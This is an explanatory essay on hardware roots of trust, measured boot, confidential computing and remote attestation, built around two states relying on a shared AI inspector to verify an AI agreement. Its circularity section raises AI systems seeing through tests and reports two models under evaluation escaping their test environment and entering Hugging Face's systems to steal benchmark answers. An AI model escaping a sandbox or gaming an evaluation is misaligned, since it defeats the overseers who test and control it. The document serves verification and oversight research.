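# What hardware roots of trust and remote attestation can establish about an AI system

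## Why an AI enforcer is hard to trust, and what hardware is asked to add

A hardware root of trust is the small part of a computer's hardware that users have to assume works correctly, because nothing beneath it checks it. It is the starting point for remote attestation, in which a chip records the software loaded on it, signs the record with a secret key and sends the result to a distant party. That party can then learn something about a computer it does not own and may never see. Much of the technique's commercial use came from cloud computing, where customers wanted to keep private data from the people running the machines. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes AI services from Apple, Google and WhatsApp that use it in this way.

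An AI system is also software, made up of code and weights. The code is a more or less ordinary program. The weights are numbers set by training, many billions of them in a large model, and together with the code they determine how the system turns inputs into outputs. A chip can in principle record both the code and the weights, so attestation might be able to do something harder than protect privacy in the cloud. It might show one government that a particular AI system, and no other, is running on another government's computers.

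### The request of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, reprints the full text, with 1,224 signatures at the time. The signatories write that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

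The request is narrower than a call for a pause, since it asks no company to slow down now (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But senior AI leaders signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

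The statement does not specify which tools. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of what they might have to prove: that a set of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones; that training follows agreed code and data; or that certain machines are running a specific model that has passed certain evaluations. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in the answer, but the examples are useful because each is a claim that somebody could check.

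The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The Washington think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. On 24 November, twelve authors, including Americans and Chinese, published a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discusses approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It also cautions that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need further research and testing.

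### A shared inspector

Suppose two states, A and B, agree to limit how far AI systems may design their own successors. The evidence of compliance is in experiment logs, code repositories, records of computer use and staff messages. This is far more than a team of people could read, and it is the material each side least wants the other to see. So A and B agree to use one AI system as the inspector. One copy runs in a data centre in A and reads the records of A's laboratories, and an identical copy does the same in B. Each copy may send out only one of two messages, either that it found no violation or that human inspectors should come.

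State B then depends on a machine in State A that A's engineers can physically access, and State A depends in the same way on the copy in B.

The case is invented, but people have proposed most of its parts. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* includes AI intermediaries that monitor deals confidentially and cannot pass what they read to the other side. Forethought lists this last of six technologies, ordered roughly by how achievable they are now. The restriction to two messages resembles a design in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), in which a capable model acts as the trusted third party between people who distrust each other. The model keeps no memory between uses, and its operators limit its output to a few approved words. A single approved word cannot convey a trade secret, but the model can still choose the wrong word.

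AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the states do not need an AI enforcer. It proposes that American and Chinese human inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with access to the buildings and read-only access to communications, code and logs. The inspectors would see many secrets, but the commentary argues that states can already steal most of them. Mutual inspection is also the norm in bilateral arms control agreements, where Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 61 verification mechanisms, 58 of which have each party inspect the other. A shared inspector of any kind would depart from that practice, though the negotiators of those agreements had no machine that could do an inspector's reading.

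Even so, human inspection also ends up relying on AI. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors might have the company's own AI agents, or "trusted external AIs", search the mass of data for possible violations. If the inspectors look only at what an AI flags, they are trusting it not to have missed or hidden violations in the rest, and they need a reason for that trust.

### The circularity problem

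The difficulty with the inspector can be put as an argument.

1. A and B want an AI inspector because neither accepts the other's word that it is keeping the agreement.
2. A state can safely act on the inspector's verdicts only if it knows that the inspector is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims it is meant to pursue, including when nobody is testing it.
3. At present, assurance of alignment can come from the inspector's makers, from tests of its behaviour, or from other AI systems that have examined it.
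4. The makers belong to one of the two sides or answer to it, so the other side has no more reason to accept their word than it had in premise 1.
5. Tests show how the inspector behaves under test, and a capable system may see through the test.
6. Another AI system needs the same assurance before its opinion counts for anything.
7. So neither state can get the knowledge that premise 2 demands, and relying on the inspector takes the very trust whose absence made them want one.

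Premise 4 has broad support where the makers are companies reporting on themselves. The United Nations (2025), in a brief on verifying frontier AI, states that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Outside oversight is also young, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best third-party assessments of AI lack features that are standard in more established industries. Rivals could in theory test each other's systems, but that is hard to arrange even within one country. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI only "nearly agreed" to stress-test each other's public models. A and B could instead build the inspector together, which would weaken the premise considerably, but each side's engineers would still need tests to satisfy themselves that the other's had planted nothing in the code or the training data.

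One signatory of the July statement, a Google DeepMind employee whom Zvi quotes under the name Xerxes, makes the same distinction as premise 5: researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement. An incident from the same month illustrates a related problem. Two OpenAI models under evaluation on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment and, Nolan reports, entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's answers. That account does not involve models behaving well because they recognised a test, but it does show that a system can pursue a good score in a way its testers never intended.

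Premise 6 is the one I would expect readers to accept too quickly.

Deseret News (2026) quotes another signatory, Leo He of Google, as saying that no AI system should be the sole judge of whether its successor is safe to deploy. This principle allows AI systems to be among several judges, and judges of different origin might catch what one misses. But they would have to be independent of each other, and someone would have to establish that they are.

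Premise 2 is probably the weakest step. States rarely know that a verification method works, and they act when they think cheating is likely enough to be detected. An inspector that is fairly likely to be aligned might meet that standard for a modest agreement but not for one on which a state's survival depends. On this reading, the circle is a shortage of reasons for confidence, so anything that provides some helps.

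Hardware is meant to show that the running system is the one that was tested, which the six premises do not address. Suppose scientists from A and B test the inspector together for six months and both teams are satisfied. A then installs its copy. B cannot tell whether A installed the tested system or a retrained twin that overlooks three particular laboratories, so even perfect tests would be of no use to B.

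### Four questions in one

"Can we trust the inspector?" runs together four questions that need different evidence.

B needs to know that the answers to its queries come from the machine that reads the laboratories' records. Otherwise, A could keep an unaltered copy of the inspector on a spare computer to answer B while a different machine reads the records.

Checking which code and weights the AI is running would reveal the retrained twin. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that properly designed systems can produce tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, and that outsiders need not take the developer's word for these records.

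A record of what a chip loaded cannot settle how that system will behave. A signature over an AI inspector's weights is equally valid whether the inspector is loyal or disloyal. More generally, Gloria Z notes that attestation can establish that a specific program is in place, but not that the program follows the agreed policy. Amodo's example of a model that has passed certain evaluations thus contains two claims, that this is the model and that it passed. Hardware may help with the first. The second depends on the tests, and the significance of passing depends on how well they predict the model's behavior.

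If a chip in A reports on the inspector, B is relying on whoever designed and made the chip, and that company may be subject to A's laws. Gloria Z warns that without a way to audit the hardware, the method only shifts trust to the hardware's vendors.

### The basic concepts

B's engineers begin with the weights that both sides tested. Each file holds many billions of numbers, which makes comparing them directly across a border inconvenient, so the engineers compare hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Some files must share a string, since there are more possible files than strings, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. Finding a second file that matches a given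 SHA-256 string by brute force would take around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts.

A matching hash proves little if A can copy the right string from the agreement and send it. B needs to know that a chip produced the report, so the chip signs it with a digital signature. The signer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and any change to the message makes the check fail. Nobody knows a feasible way to forge a signature that passes without the private key.

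B now knows that some key signed the hash, but not whose key it was. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. In the arrangement Gloria Z describes, each chip has a unique secret key fused into it. That key certifies the attestation keys that sign the reports, and a chain of certificates leads back to the chip's manufacturer. B checks each link up to the manufacturer's root certificate, which B has to accept without further proof.

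The chip must also have recorded the right thing. Before an operating system starts, a computer runs firmware, low-level software that sets up the memory and attached devices and loads what comes next. Software that runs early can interfere with what runs later, so corrupt firmware could undermine an honest inspector. Checks on the firmware must start from a root of trust, which is typically a little code in the chip's read-only memory together with the chip's fused key, though Gloria Z applies the term to the manufacturers that create the keys.

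The trusted computing base is larger than the root of trust, which is its foundation. It includes all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the inspector, it would include the processor's security features and firmware, and usually much of the operating system. A fault in any of these could let a false report pass as a true one, so engineers try to keep the base small.

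The prover is the party that runs the machine and makes a claim about it, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. A is the prover and B the verifier for the copy of the inspector in A's data centre, and the roles are reversed for the copy in B's. In commercial use, the concern is that the prover is a dishonest operator cutting corners. Under a treaty, Gloria Z notes, the prover is a state with physical access to the chips, an intelligence service and possible leverage over the chipmakers.

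## How measured boot and remote attestation work

State A's engineers have installed the inspector and switched on the machine. Several other programs run before the inspector reads its first laboratory record, and any of them could replace it with a different system. State B therefore needs a record of the start-up that A's engineers cannot edit afterwards. B also needs some protection for the inspector while it runs, because the same engineers administer the machine. Measured boot creates the record, a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the running inspector, and remote attestation sends B the record in a form it can check.

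### From power-on to the inspector

When a processor powers on, it first runs code from a small read-only memory on the chip. That code loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the bootloader, which finds the operating system's kernel and loads it into memory. The kernel, which controls the hardware on behalf of every other program, then starts the application, in this case the inspector.

In a measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next stage and stores this hash, called a measurement, before handing over control. The read-only code measures the firmware, the firmware measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel and its settings, and the kernel can then measure the application.

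Measured boot is useful because each stage is recorded before it runs. A corrupt bootloader could record a false measurement of the kernel it loads, but the firmware has already recorded the bootloader itself. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) adds that the bootloader must have no way to alter what an earlier stage recorded about it.

Many computers therefore keep the measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component with its own memory and keys. *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), a specification from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, explains why the first measurement can be sound. Right after power-on, the processor runs known code from a known location, and no other code is running. The TPM cannot make this first measurement because it only stores what other components send it, so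 the root of trust has to include the start-up code as well as the TPM.

A TPM typically has 24 registers for measurements. On Linux machines, according to the UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, register 0 covers the main firmware code, register 4 the bootloader, and register 9 the files that the common bootloader GRUB reads, including the kernel. The real sequence is much longer than the five stages above. For example, strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* lists 136 events from an Ubuntu computer's boot log.

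### The extend rule

The TPM has to fit all those events into a few registers without letting a later program overwrite an earlier entry. It does so by never letting software write a value into a register directly. Software can only extend the register:

new register = H(old register, H(component))

H is a hash function, and H(component) is the hash of the component about to run. Apart from a reset, the Trusted Computing Group allows no other way to change a register. The registers that hold the boot record reset to their starting value only when the machine restarts.

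In a toy version, let H(a, b) = (7a + b) mod 101, the remainder after dividing 7a + b by 101. The register starts at 0, and the three components have the hashes 12, 45 and 30.

- After the first component, the register reads 7 × 0 + 12 = 12.
- After the second, 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, which leaves 28.
- After the third, 7 × 28 + 30 = 226, which leaves 24.

B expects to see 24. Two small changes to the start-up give quite different results:

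| Start-up | Component hashes | Register after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12, 45, 30 | 12, 28, **24** |
| Second component altered | 12, 46, 30 | 12, 29, **31** |
| First two components swapped | 45, 12, 30 | 45, 24, **97** |

The toy function is easy to defeat. Suppose the altered component is a malicious bootloader, and the register holds 29 when it takes control. The bootloader needs a number x for which 7 × 29 + x leaves 24, and x = 23 works. If it extends the register with 23 instead of the kernel's true hash, the register ends at 24, just as it would after a clean boot. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a feasible way to find such an x.

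If the register doesn't match the expected value, B can't tell what went wrong from that number alone, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The log can be stored on an ordinary disk because B checks it by replaying it through the extend rule and comparing the result with the register. If A's engineers change the entry 46 to 45, the replay gives 24, but the register holds 31. If the results match, B goes through the entries in order and should stop at the first one it does not accept, since a bad component can record false measurements of the components after it.

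### Refusing and recording

Secure boot uses the same chain differently. Each stage runs the next only if it is signed with an approved key. This is a good way for A to keep malicious software off its own machines. It does less for B, because B gets no evidence of a check that happens inside A's data centre, and the owner of a computer can often turn the check off or add its own keys. The check also accepts every version signed with an approved key, which may include an older one with a known bug.

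Measured boot lets anything run. The Trusted Computing Group's specification allows a platform to enter any state, including an insecure one, but requires it to report that state accurately. The retrained twin from the previous section would start normally on a machine with measured boot. B would find out when it read the measurements, and would then decide what to do.

A machine can use both secure boot and measured boot. On a Linux computer, register 7 of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) records whether secure boot was on and which certificates it accepted, so measured boot can give a remote verifier evidence about secure boot.

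### Protecting the inspector from the machine's owner

Even when the boot record is correct, an administrator of an ordinary computer can change the approved inspector's memory after the inspector has started. In a cloud data centre, the hypervisor has this power. It is the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, and it can read and write the memory of each.

A TEE takes away much of this power by isolating and encrypting memory. The hardware controls which software can access each region of memory, and the processor encrypts data before sending it to the separate memory chips, so the data is readable only inside the processor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how one chipmaker does this. A security processor on the same chip generates a key for each virtual machine and passes it to the memory controller along a path that the hypervisor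 cannot reach. The hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs and which physical memory it gets, but it can read that memory only as ciphertext.

Encryption alone does not stop tampering. Suppose A's hypervisor saves an encrypted copy of a page of the inspector's memory on Monday. On Tuesday, the inspector notes on that page that one laboratory has broken the agreement. The hypervisor cannot read the note, but it can put Monday's copy back. The page then decrypts normally, and the note is gone. AMD's first two generations of encrypted virtual machines, SEV and SEV-ES, had no defence against this.

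SEV-SNP, the current design, adds a table that records each physical memory page's owner, the address where the page should appear, and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. The hardware blocks the hypervisor from writing to a page that belongs to a virtual machine. To restore Monday's copy, the hypervisor would have to reassign the page, and any reassignment marks the page as not accepted. Only the virtual machine can accept it again. The next time the inspector accesses the page, the processor raises an exception, and properly written software inside the virtual machine stops. A read from private memory therefore returns the last value written there or fails visibly.

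This holds against hostile software. Asad and colleagues state that the design does not protect against invasive physical attacks and relies on whoever houses the machine not to attempt them. It also does not guarantee availability, so A can always switch the inspector off.

There are two main types of TEE. An enclave protects a single program, and Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is the best-known example. The operating system stays outside, which keeps the trusted computing base small, but developers had to write software specially for SGX, and early versions offered little memory. A confidential virtual machine protects a whole virtual computer, including its operating system. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) dates the shift towards this type to AMD's SEV-SNP in 2020 and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) in 2021. Existing software runs in it unchanged, but the trusted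 computing base is larger because it includes the guest operating system, and any bugs there are inside the protected area. An AI inspector needs an operating system and a lot of supporting software, so it would most likely run in a confidential virtual machine, with separate protection for its graphics processors.

The launch of a confidential virtual machine has its own measurement. In SEV-SNP, the hypervisor loads the initial contents page by page. For each page, the security processor applies a version of the extend rule, computing a new digest from the previous digest and the page's hash, address, type and access permissions. Because the address is included, the same code at a different address gives a different result. A typical launch measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, kernel settings, small starting file system and initial processor state. Because the security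 processor makes the record itself, B does not have to rely on the hypervisor or the host's operating system.

SEV-SNP can also refuse to run a virtual machine whose measurement differs from the expected one. The owner signs the expected measurement in advance, and the security processor compares it with the actual one at the end of the launch. If they match, later attestation reports include a hash of the key that authorised the launch. A and B could use this option so that the inspector starts only from a version both have approved, and B would notice from the reports if A had left the check out.

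### One attestation, step by step

The usual vocabulary for remote attestation comes from RFC 9334, which Birkholz and colleagues wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force. It is an informational document, not a formal internet standard. The *attester* is the device that produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* appraises the evidence, and the *relying party* acts on the result. An *endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign, and a *reference value provider* supplies the measurements the verifier should expect.

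Suppose the inspector runs on an AMD processor. A is still the prover, its machine is the attester, and AMD is the endorser. The joint team that built and tested the inspector provides the reference values. B's engineers are the verifier, and B's government is the relying party. One round goes as follows.

1. B's engineers generate a long random number that they have never used before, called a nonce, and send it to the machine as a challenge.
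2. Inside the confidential virtual machine, the inspector's software creates a new pair of keys. It hashes the nonce together with the public key and passes the hash to the security processor, along with a request for a report.
3. The security processor assembles a report of about one kilobyte. It contains the launch measurement, the hash from step 2, the firmware versions, and whether the virtual machine's settings allow debugging, which would let an outsider look inside. The security processor signs all this with a key that it derives from secrets fused into the chip and from the firmware versions.
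4. B's engineers receive the report and the public key. They check that AMD's root key signed an intermediate key and that the intermediate key signed the certificate for this chip, and they look up whether AMD has revoked it. They use their own stored copy of the root certificate, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one.
5. They check the signature on the report. Then they recompute the hash from the nonce and the public key, compare the launch measurement with the reference value, and reject the report if the settings allow debugging or the firmware is older than they permit.
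6. If everything matches, B opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of the new private key can complete. Through it, B sends a secret, such as the key that unlocks the inspector's encrypted files.

The last step makes the check effective. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that an attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only logs it where nobody looks. Here, if A starts a substitute for the inspector, the substitute's measurement won't match and it won't get the key. RFC 9334 describes a similar case, in which a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that has passed attestation.

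The public key in step 2 prevents the swap described in the previous section, where A keeps an honest inspector on a spare computer to answer B's questions. A report describes an environment, and *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that something more has to tie that environment to the other end of the connection. Here the private key exists only in the protected memory of the virtual machine that the report describes, so a verdict that arrives over the connection comes from that virtual machine. B still does not know whether the inspector saw the real laboratory records, because A controls the virtual machine's disks and network connections. The inspector has to accept the data they deliver or find some other way to check it.

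A must also be unable to make the chip sign an invented report. The TPM specification prevents this by requiring every statement that the TPM generates about its own state to begin with a reserved value. The TPM will not use its attestation key to sign a message from outside that begins with this value.

Before A and B can rely on the comparison in step 5, they have to know that the reference value matches the source code they reviewed. The surest way is for each side to compile the code and compute the measurement separately. This works only if both builds are identical to the last byte, because even a different timestamp inside a program changes the measurement.

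### Passports and background checks

In this example, B's engineers did all the checking. RFC 9334 describes two general arrangements for checking evidence. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier and gets back a signed result, which it can show to any relying party, as a traveller shows a passport at a border. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to a verifier, as an employer contacts an applicant's former employers. The relying party and the verifier can also be the same machine, which is roughly the case for B.

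Both models are in commercial use. In *Remote Attestation*, the AI company Cohere describes its encrypted service, which uses one model or the other depending on the processor. With AMD processors, software on the customer's side sends a fresh nonce and appraises the processor's evidence itself. With Intel processors, an Intel service appraises the evidence and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes.

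The passport model is convenient where many parties rely on the same machine, because each needs to recognise only one signer. B would have to trust another organisation, though, and a token could be minutes old when it arrives. Two states that distrust each other would probably prefer to run the background check themselves. They would still depend on the chip's manufacturer, whose certificates both models use.

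### What follows from a valid report

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, reduces the verifier's work to three checks: the signature traces back to the manufacturer, the measurement matches the reference value, and the nonce is fresh. If all three pass, the verifier can conclude only that a chip holding a certified key recorded this launch state and answered after the challenge was sent.

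A challenge establishes only when the chip signed the report. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in a report may be much older than its signature. If the inspector started on 1 March and B sends a challenge on 1 June, a valid reply shows that the chip signed the report in June, but the launch measurement in it is still from March.

Even this narrow conclusion needs six premises, and the falsity of any one would give A a way to cheat.

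1. The hash function and the signature scheme are secure. Otherwise, A could build a twin with the approved measurement or forge the signature.
2. B's challenge was new and unpredictable. Otherwise, A could have collected the answer earlier, while the approved inspector was still installed.
3. B holds the manufacturer's true root certificate, and B's own software carries out every check. Otherwise, A could supply a chain of certificates that it made itself.
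4. The manufacturer has certified only keys that belong to genuine chips, and nobody else can use its signing keys. Otherwise, whoever controls those keys could certify a chip that does not exist.
5. The chip's private key has stayed inside the chip. Otherwise, A could sign any measurement on any computer. (Researchers have extracted the secret behind these keys from one generation of AMD processors.)
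6. The hardware and firmware that take the measurement work correctly. Otherwise, a genuine chip could put a genuine signature on a false record.

B can make premises 1 to 3 more likely to hold by choosing sound algorithms and writing its own verification software carefully. The protocol produces no evidence for premises 4 to 6.

B wants to know more than that a chip recorded a number, and each further conclusion requires more premises. To infer that the *tested inspector* started, B needs two more.

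7. The reference value belongs to the software that both sides tested.
8. The measurement covers everything that affects how the inspector behaves, including its weights.

To infer that the verdicts come from that inspector, B also has to assume the following.

9. The TEE has kept A out of the virtual machine's memory, so the private key for the connection is still secret and the inspector's data are its own.

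And to infer that the inspector is still the one that started, B needs one last premise.

10. Nothing that matters has changed since the launch.

Even when all ten premises are true, B might also draw conclusions that do not follow from a valid report. The report does not give the chip's location, but it can include an identifier for the individual chip, so B could keep a list of processors that its own staff have seen installed and accept reports only from those. The report also covers only one virtual machine. As Gloria Z points out, a hypervisor could start a second one that runs a different model or bypasses all monitoring, and the first would not detect it.

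### The machine an hour later

Suppose the inspector starts at nine o'clock with the approved launch measurement, 24 in the toy example. At half past nine it opens a malformed document from one of A's laboratories. The document exploits a bug in the program that reads it, and A's engineers gain control of the inspector. No stage of the boot has run again, so nothing has extended the register. When B sends a new challenge at ten o'clock, the chip signs a fresh, valid reply in which the measurement is still 24.

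B could request attestation every minute and always get the same answer, because the nonce rules out an old signature but the signed record has not changed. Encrypted memory does not help either, because the document came in through the channel meant for documents. An AI inspector is rather exposed to this kind of attack, since its job is to read large amounts of material from the party it inspects.

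Software also routinely changes after launch. The SEV-SNP launch measurement leaves out file systems that the virtual machine opens later and code it downloads. *Two-Way Confidential VMs* finds that deployed attestations in their basic form give assurance only about the launch, even though kernels, drivers and applications continue to load while the system runs. Cloud customers often get little or no information about the code that runs inside their virtual machine.

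One way engineers can narrow the gap is to keep recording measurements after launch. Intel's TDX stores the launch measurement in one register and provides four more for components that load afterwards, according to *Proof of Cloud* (2025). Linux can also keep a log of measurements taken while the system runs, and TPM register 10 protects that log. Later software cannot erase these entries. But the operating system makes them, so an attacker who controls the kernel can stop adding new ones.

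Another approach is to fix the later files in advance. The launch measurement can include a single hash that commits to the contents of an entire disk. The kernel checks each block against that hash as it reads it, so A cannot swap a file on the disk without causing an error. The designers can also remove some routes into the machine by leaving out features that make changes easy, such as remote login and tools for installing new software, though the inspector still has to read documents.

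B could also require frequent restarts, which return the machine to a known state and remove malicious code that exists only in memory. However, A could compromise the machine again by resending the same malformed document. Some processors can begin a new chain of measurements without a full reboot.

None of these methods measures the working memory of a running program. That would be hard because the memory changes constantly and there is no single correct value to compare it with. Premise 10 is therefore mostly a claim that the software is good enough that nothing A can feed the inspector will let A take it over. A signature cannot support that claim, so B's confidence at ten o'clock depends on how thoroughly both sides searched the document reader for bugs before they agreed that 24 was the right number.

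## What must be measured to identify an AI system

The launch measurement in A's data centre covers the firmware, kernel and starting files of one confidential virtual machine. It usually leaves out the inspector's weights, which the machine reads from a disk after launch and copies to graphics processors (GPUs). The GPUs do most of the calculation and have their own firmware and memory. A could therefore start exactly the software B expects and then load the retrained twin. To rule this out, B needs evidence about the GPUs and about every file and setting that can change the inspector's answers.

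### From the processor to the GPUs

A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory on NVIDIA's B200, so the weights alone need six of these GPUs. An operator would probably use a standard server with eight, and each has to attest because any of them could run altered firmware.

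NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPU must be paired with a processor that runs confidential virtual machines. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how an H100 joins the protected area.

1. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware and derives an attestation key from the fused secret and the firmware's measurements.
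2. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. Both derive from it the keys that encrypt the traffic between them.
3. A checking program in the virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
4. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 records, which contain hashes of parts of its firmware and configuration.
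5. The program downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware and compares them with the records. If everything matches, the user can put the GPU to work.

The checking program runs inside the virtual machine, so the processor's measurement can cover the program's code. B can accept the program's result for the GPUs or ask for the GPUs' evidence. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a system that puts the GPU's evidence into one combined report for the whole machine, with the processor as the anchor.

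None of the 64 records identifies the inspector. NVIDIA supplies the reference values, and it does not know which weights a customer will load. A genuine GPU with approved firmware produces the same evidence whether it is about to run the tested inspector or the twin.

The eight GPUs also constantly exchange intermediate results over fast connections called NVLink. The H100 does not encrypt this traffic, and Gu and colleagues warn that someone who can tap the connections might read or alter it. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300, encrypts it.

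Sources disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that it does. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that access controls protect the memory instead, but it cites Gu and colleagues, who tested only an H100. Encryption would matter mainly against an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the memory inside. Gu and colleagues consider this difficult and likely to ruin the chip, though a state could afford to replace a few ruined chips.

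Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential-computing company Phala, found a clearer gap on B300 servers. Fabric Manager, the program that configures the switches between the GPUs, runs on the host, outside the virtual machine. The customer can verify each GPU but not this program or the routing tables it sets. A would therefore control how the inspector's GPUs are connected, and B would have to rely on the encryption to make any misrouting harmless.

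Much of the system is also closed to outsiders. Gu and colleagues could read the source code of NVIDIA's kernel driver, but not the GPU's firmware or the main parts of CUDA, the software that programs use to run work on the GPU. To find out what a hostile host could reach, they read the H100's 16-megabyte register space in about 4.2 million four-byte reads. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 locations returned other values, and NVIDIA has not published what each one does.

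The researchers then examined six data paths between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the path for control commands, the GPU and driver encrypt the contents but leave the queue's bookkeeping data readable, so a hostile host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The path for model weights runs through the closed CUDA software, so they could only infer how it should work. They found no flaw there, but B would have to trust NVIDIA about the path that matters most to the inspector.

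### What shapes the inspector's answers

The measurement must cover every component that influences how the model runs, including start-up options and environment variables. Gloria Z calls this requirement "measurement completeness". An outside audit of WhatsApp's AI service found gaps in what was measured.

| Component | What it is | What A could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers set by training | Load the retrained twin |
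| Number format (quantization) | How many bits store each weight, and how they encode it | Round the weights so coarsely that the inspector misses subtle violations |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights that adjusts a model | Train the inspector to overlook one laboratory |
| Inference code | The program that runs the model | Turn every alarm into "no violation" |
| Sampling settings | The rules for picking each word from the model's probabilities | Exclude the words that raise an alarm |
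| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before every input | State that one project is exempt |
| Tools | Programs the model can call, such as a search engine | Return edited results |
| Retrieved data | Documents the system fetches while it works | Supply forged logs |
| Memory | Notes the system keeps from earlier work | Plant a false note |

A and B can fix the weights, format, adapter, code, settings and prompt in advance, so all of these can have reference values. The same goes for tools that run inside the virtual machine. Laboratory records and the inspector's notes change every day, so nobody can know their correct hash beforehand.

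*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) deals with the two groups separately. Its system hashes the base model and adapter together once, at start-up. For each output, it signs a statement that ties the output to the model's hash, the system prompt and the inputs. B could later use these statements to establish which records led to a verdict of "no violation".

Dishonest records remain a problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trusted computer can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is right. Likewise, the inspector can prove that it read a certain server's log, but A's laboratory may have kept the forbidden experiment out of that log. Memory is easier to deal with, because A and B can do without it. An inspector with no notes would be less capable, though, since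 it could not connect something it read in March with something it read in June.

### How the weights enter the report

Software can hash the weights instead of the processor. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source program that loads the weights, computes their hash and binds it into the signed evidence. B can read the program's source code and check its measurement, which gives B a reason to believe the hash. But a bug in the program could make the hash wrong even if the chip works perfectly.

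One such bug, which is easy to introduce, is reading the file from disk once to hash it and again to load it. Since A controls the disk, A could supply the tested weights for the first reading and the twin for the second. The program should instead copy each piece into protected memory, hash it there and load that same copy.

The loading program also has to get through a terabyte. An ordinary SHA-256 hash processes a file from beginning to end on one processor core. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, splits the work:

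1. Divide the trillion weights into a million blocks of a million weights each.
2. Hash every block. This gives a million hashes of 32 bytes, or 32 megabytes in all.
3. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which leaves 500,000. Repeat until one hash, the root, remains. This takes 20 rounds.

The hash at the root of the tree identifies the whole set of weights. Hashing the pairs of hashes adds only about 64 megabytes of input to the original terabyte, and any number of cores can hash different blocks at once. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends a hash tree for very large models because hashing a whole file without one can delay deployment.

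The times below use illustrative speeds. These are assumptions, except for 10 gigabytes per second, which is roughly what Asad and Grunseid measured for one GPU's encrypted connection to the processor.

| Step | Speed | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the blocks on one core | 2 GB/s | 500 seconds |
| Hash the blocks on 16 cores | 32 GB/s | 31 seconds |
| Send the weights to one GPU after another | 10 GB/s | 100 seconds |
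| Send the weights to eight GPUs at once | 80 GB/s | 12.5 seconds |

Loading can take much longer in practice. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a model of about 63 gigabytes into a confidential B300 with standard software, and 8.4 seconds with their tuned loader. One core at the speed assumed here would hash that model in 32 seconds. That is short compared with the standard loading time but almost four times the tuned loading time, so a system with a tuned loader would need to hash in parallel.

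### What a changed hash reveals

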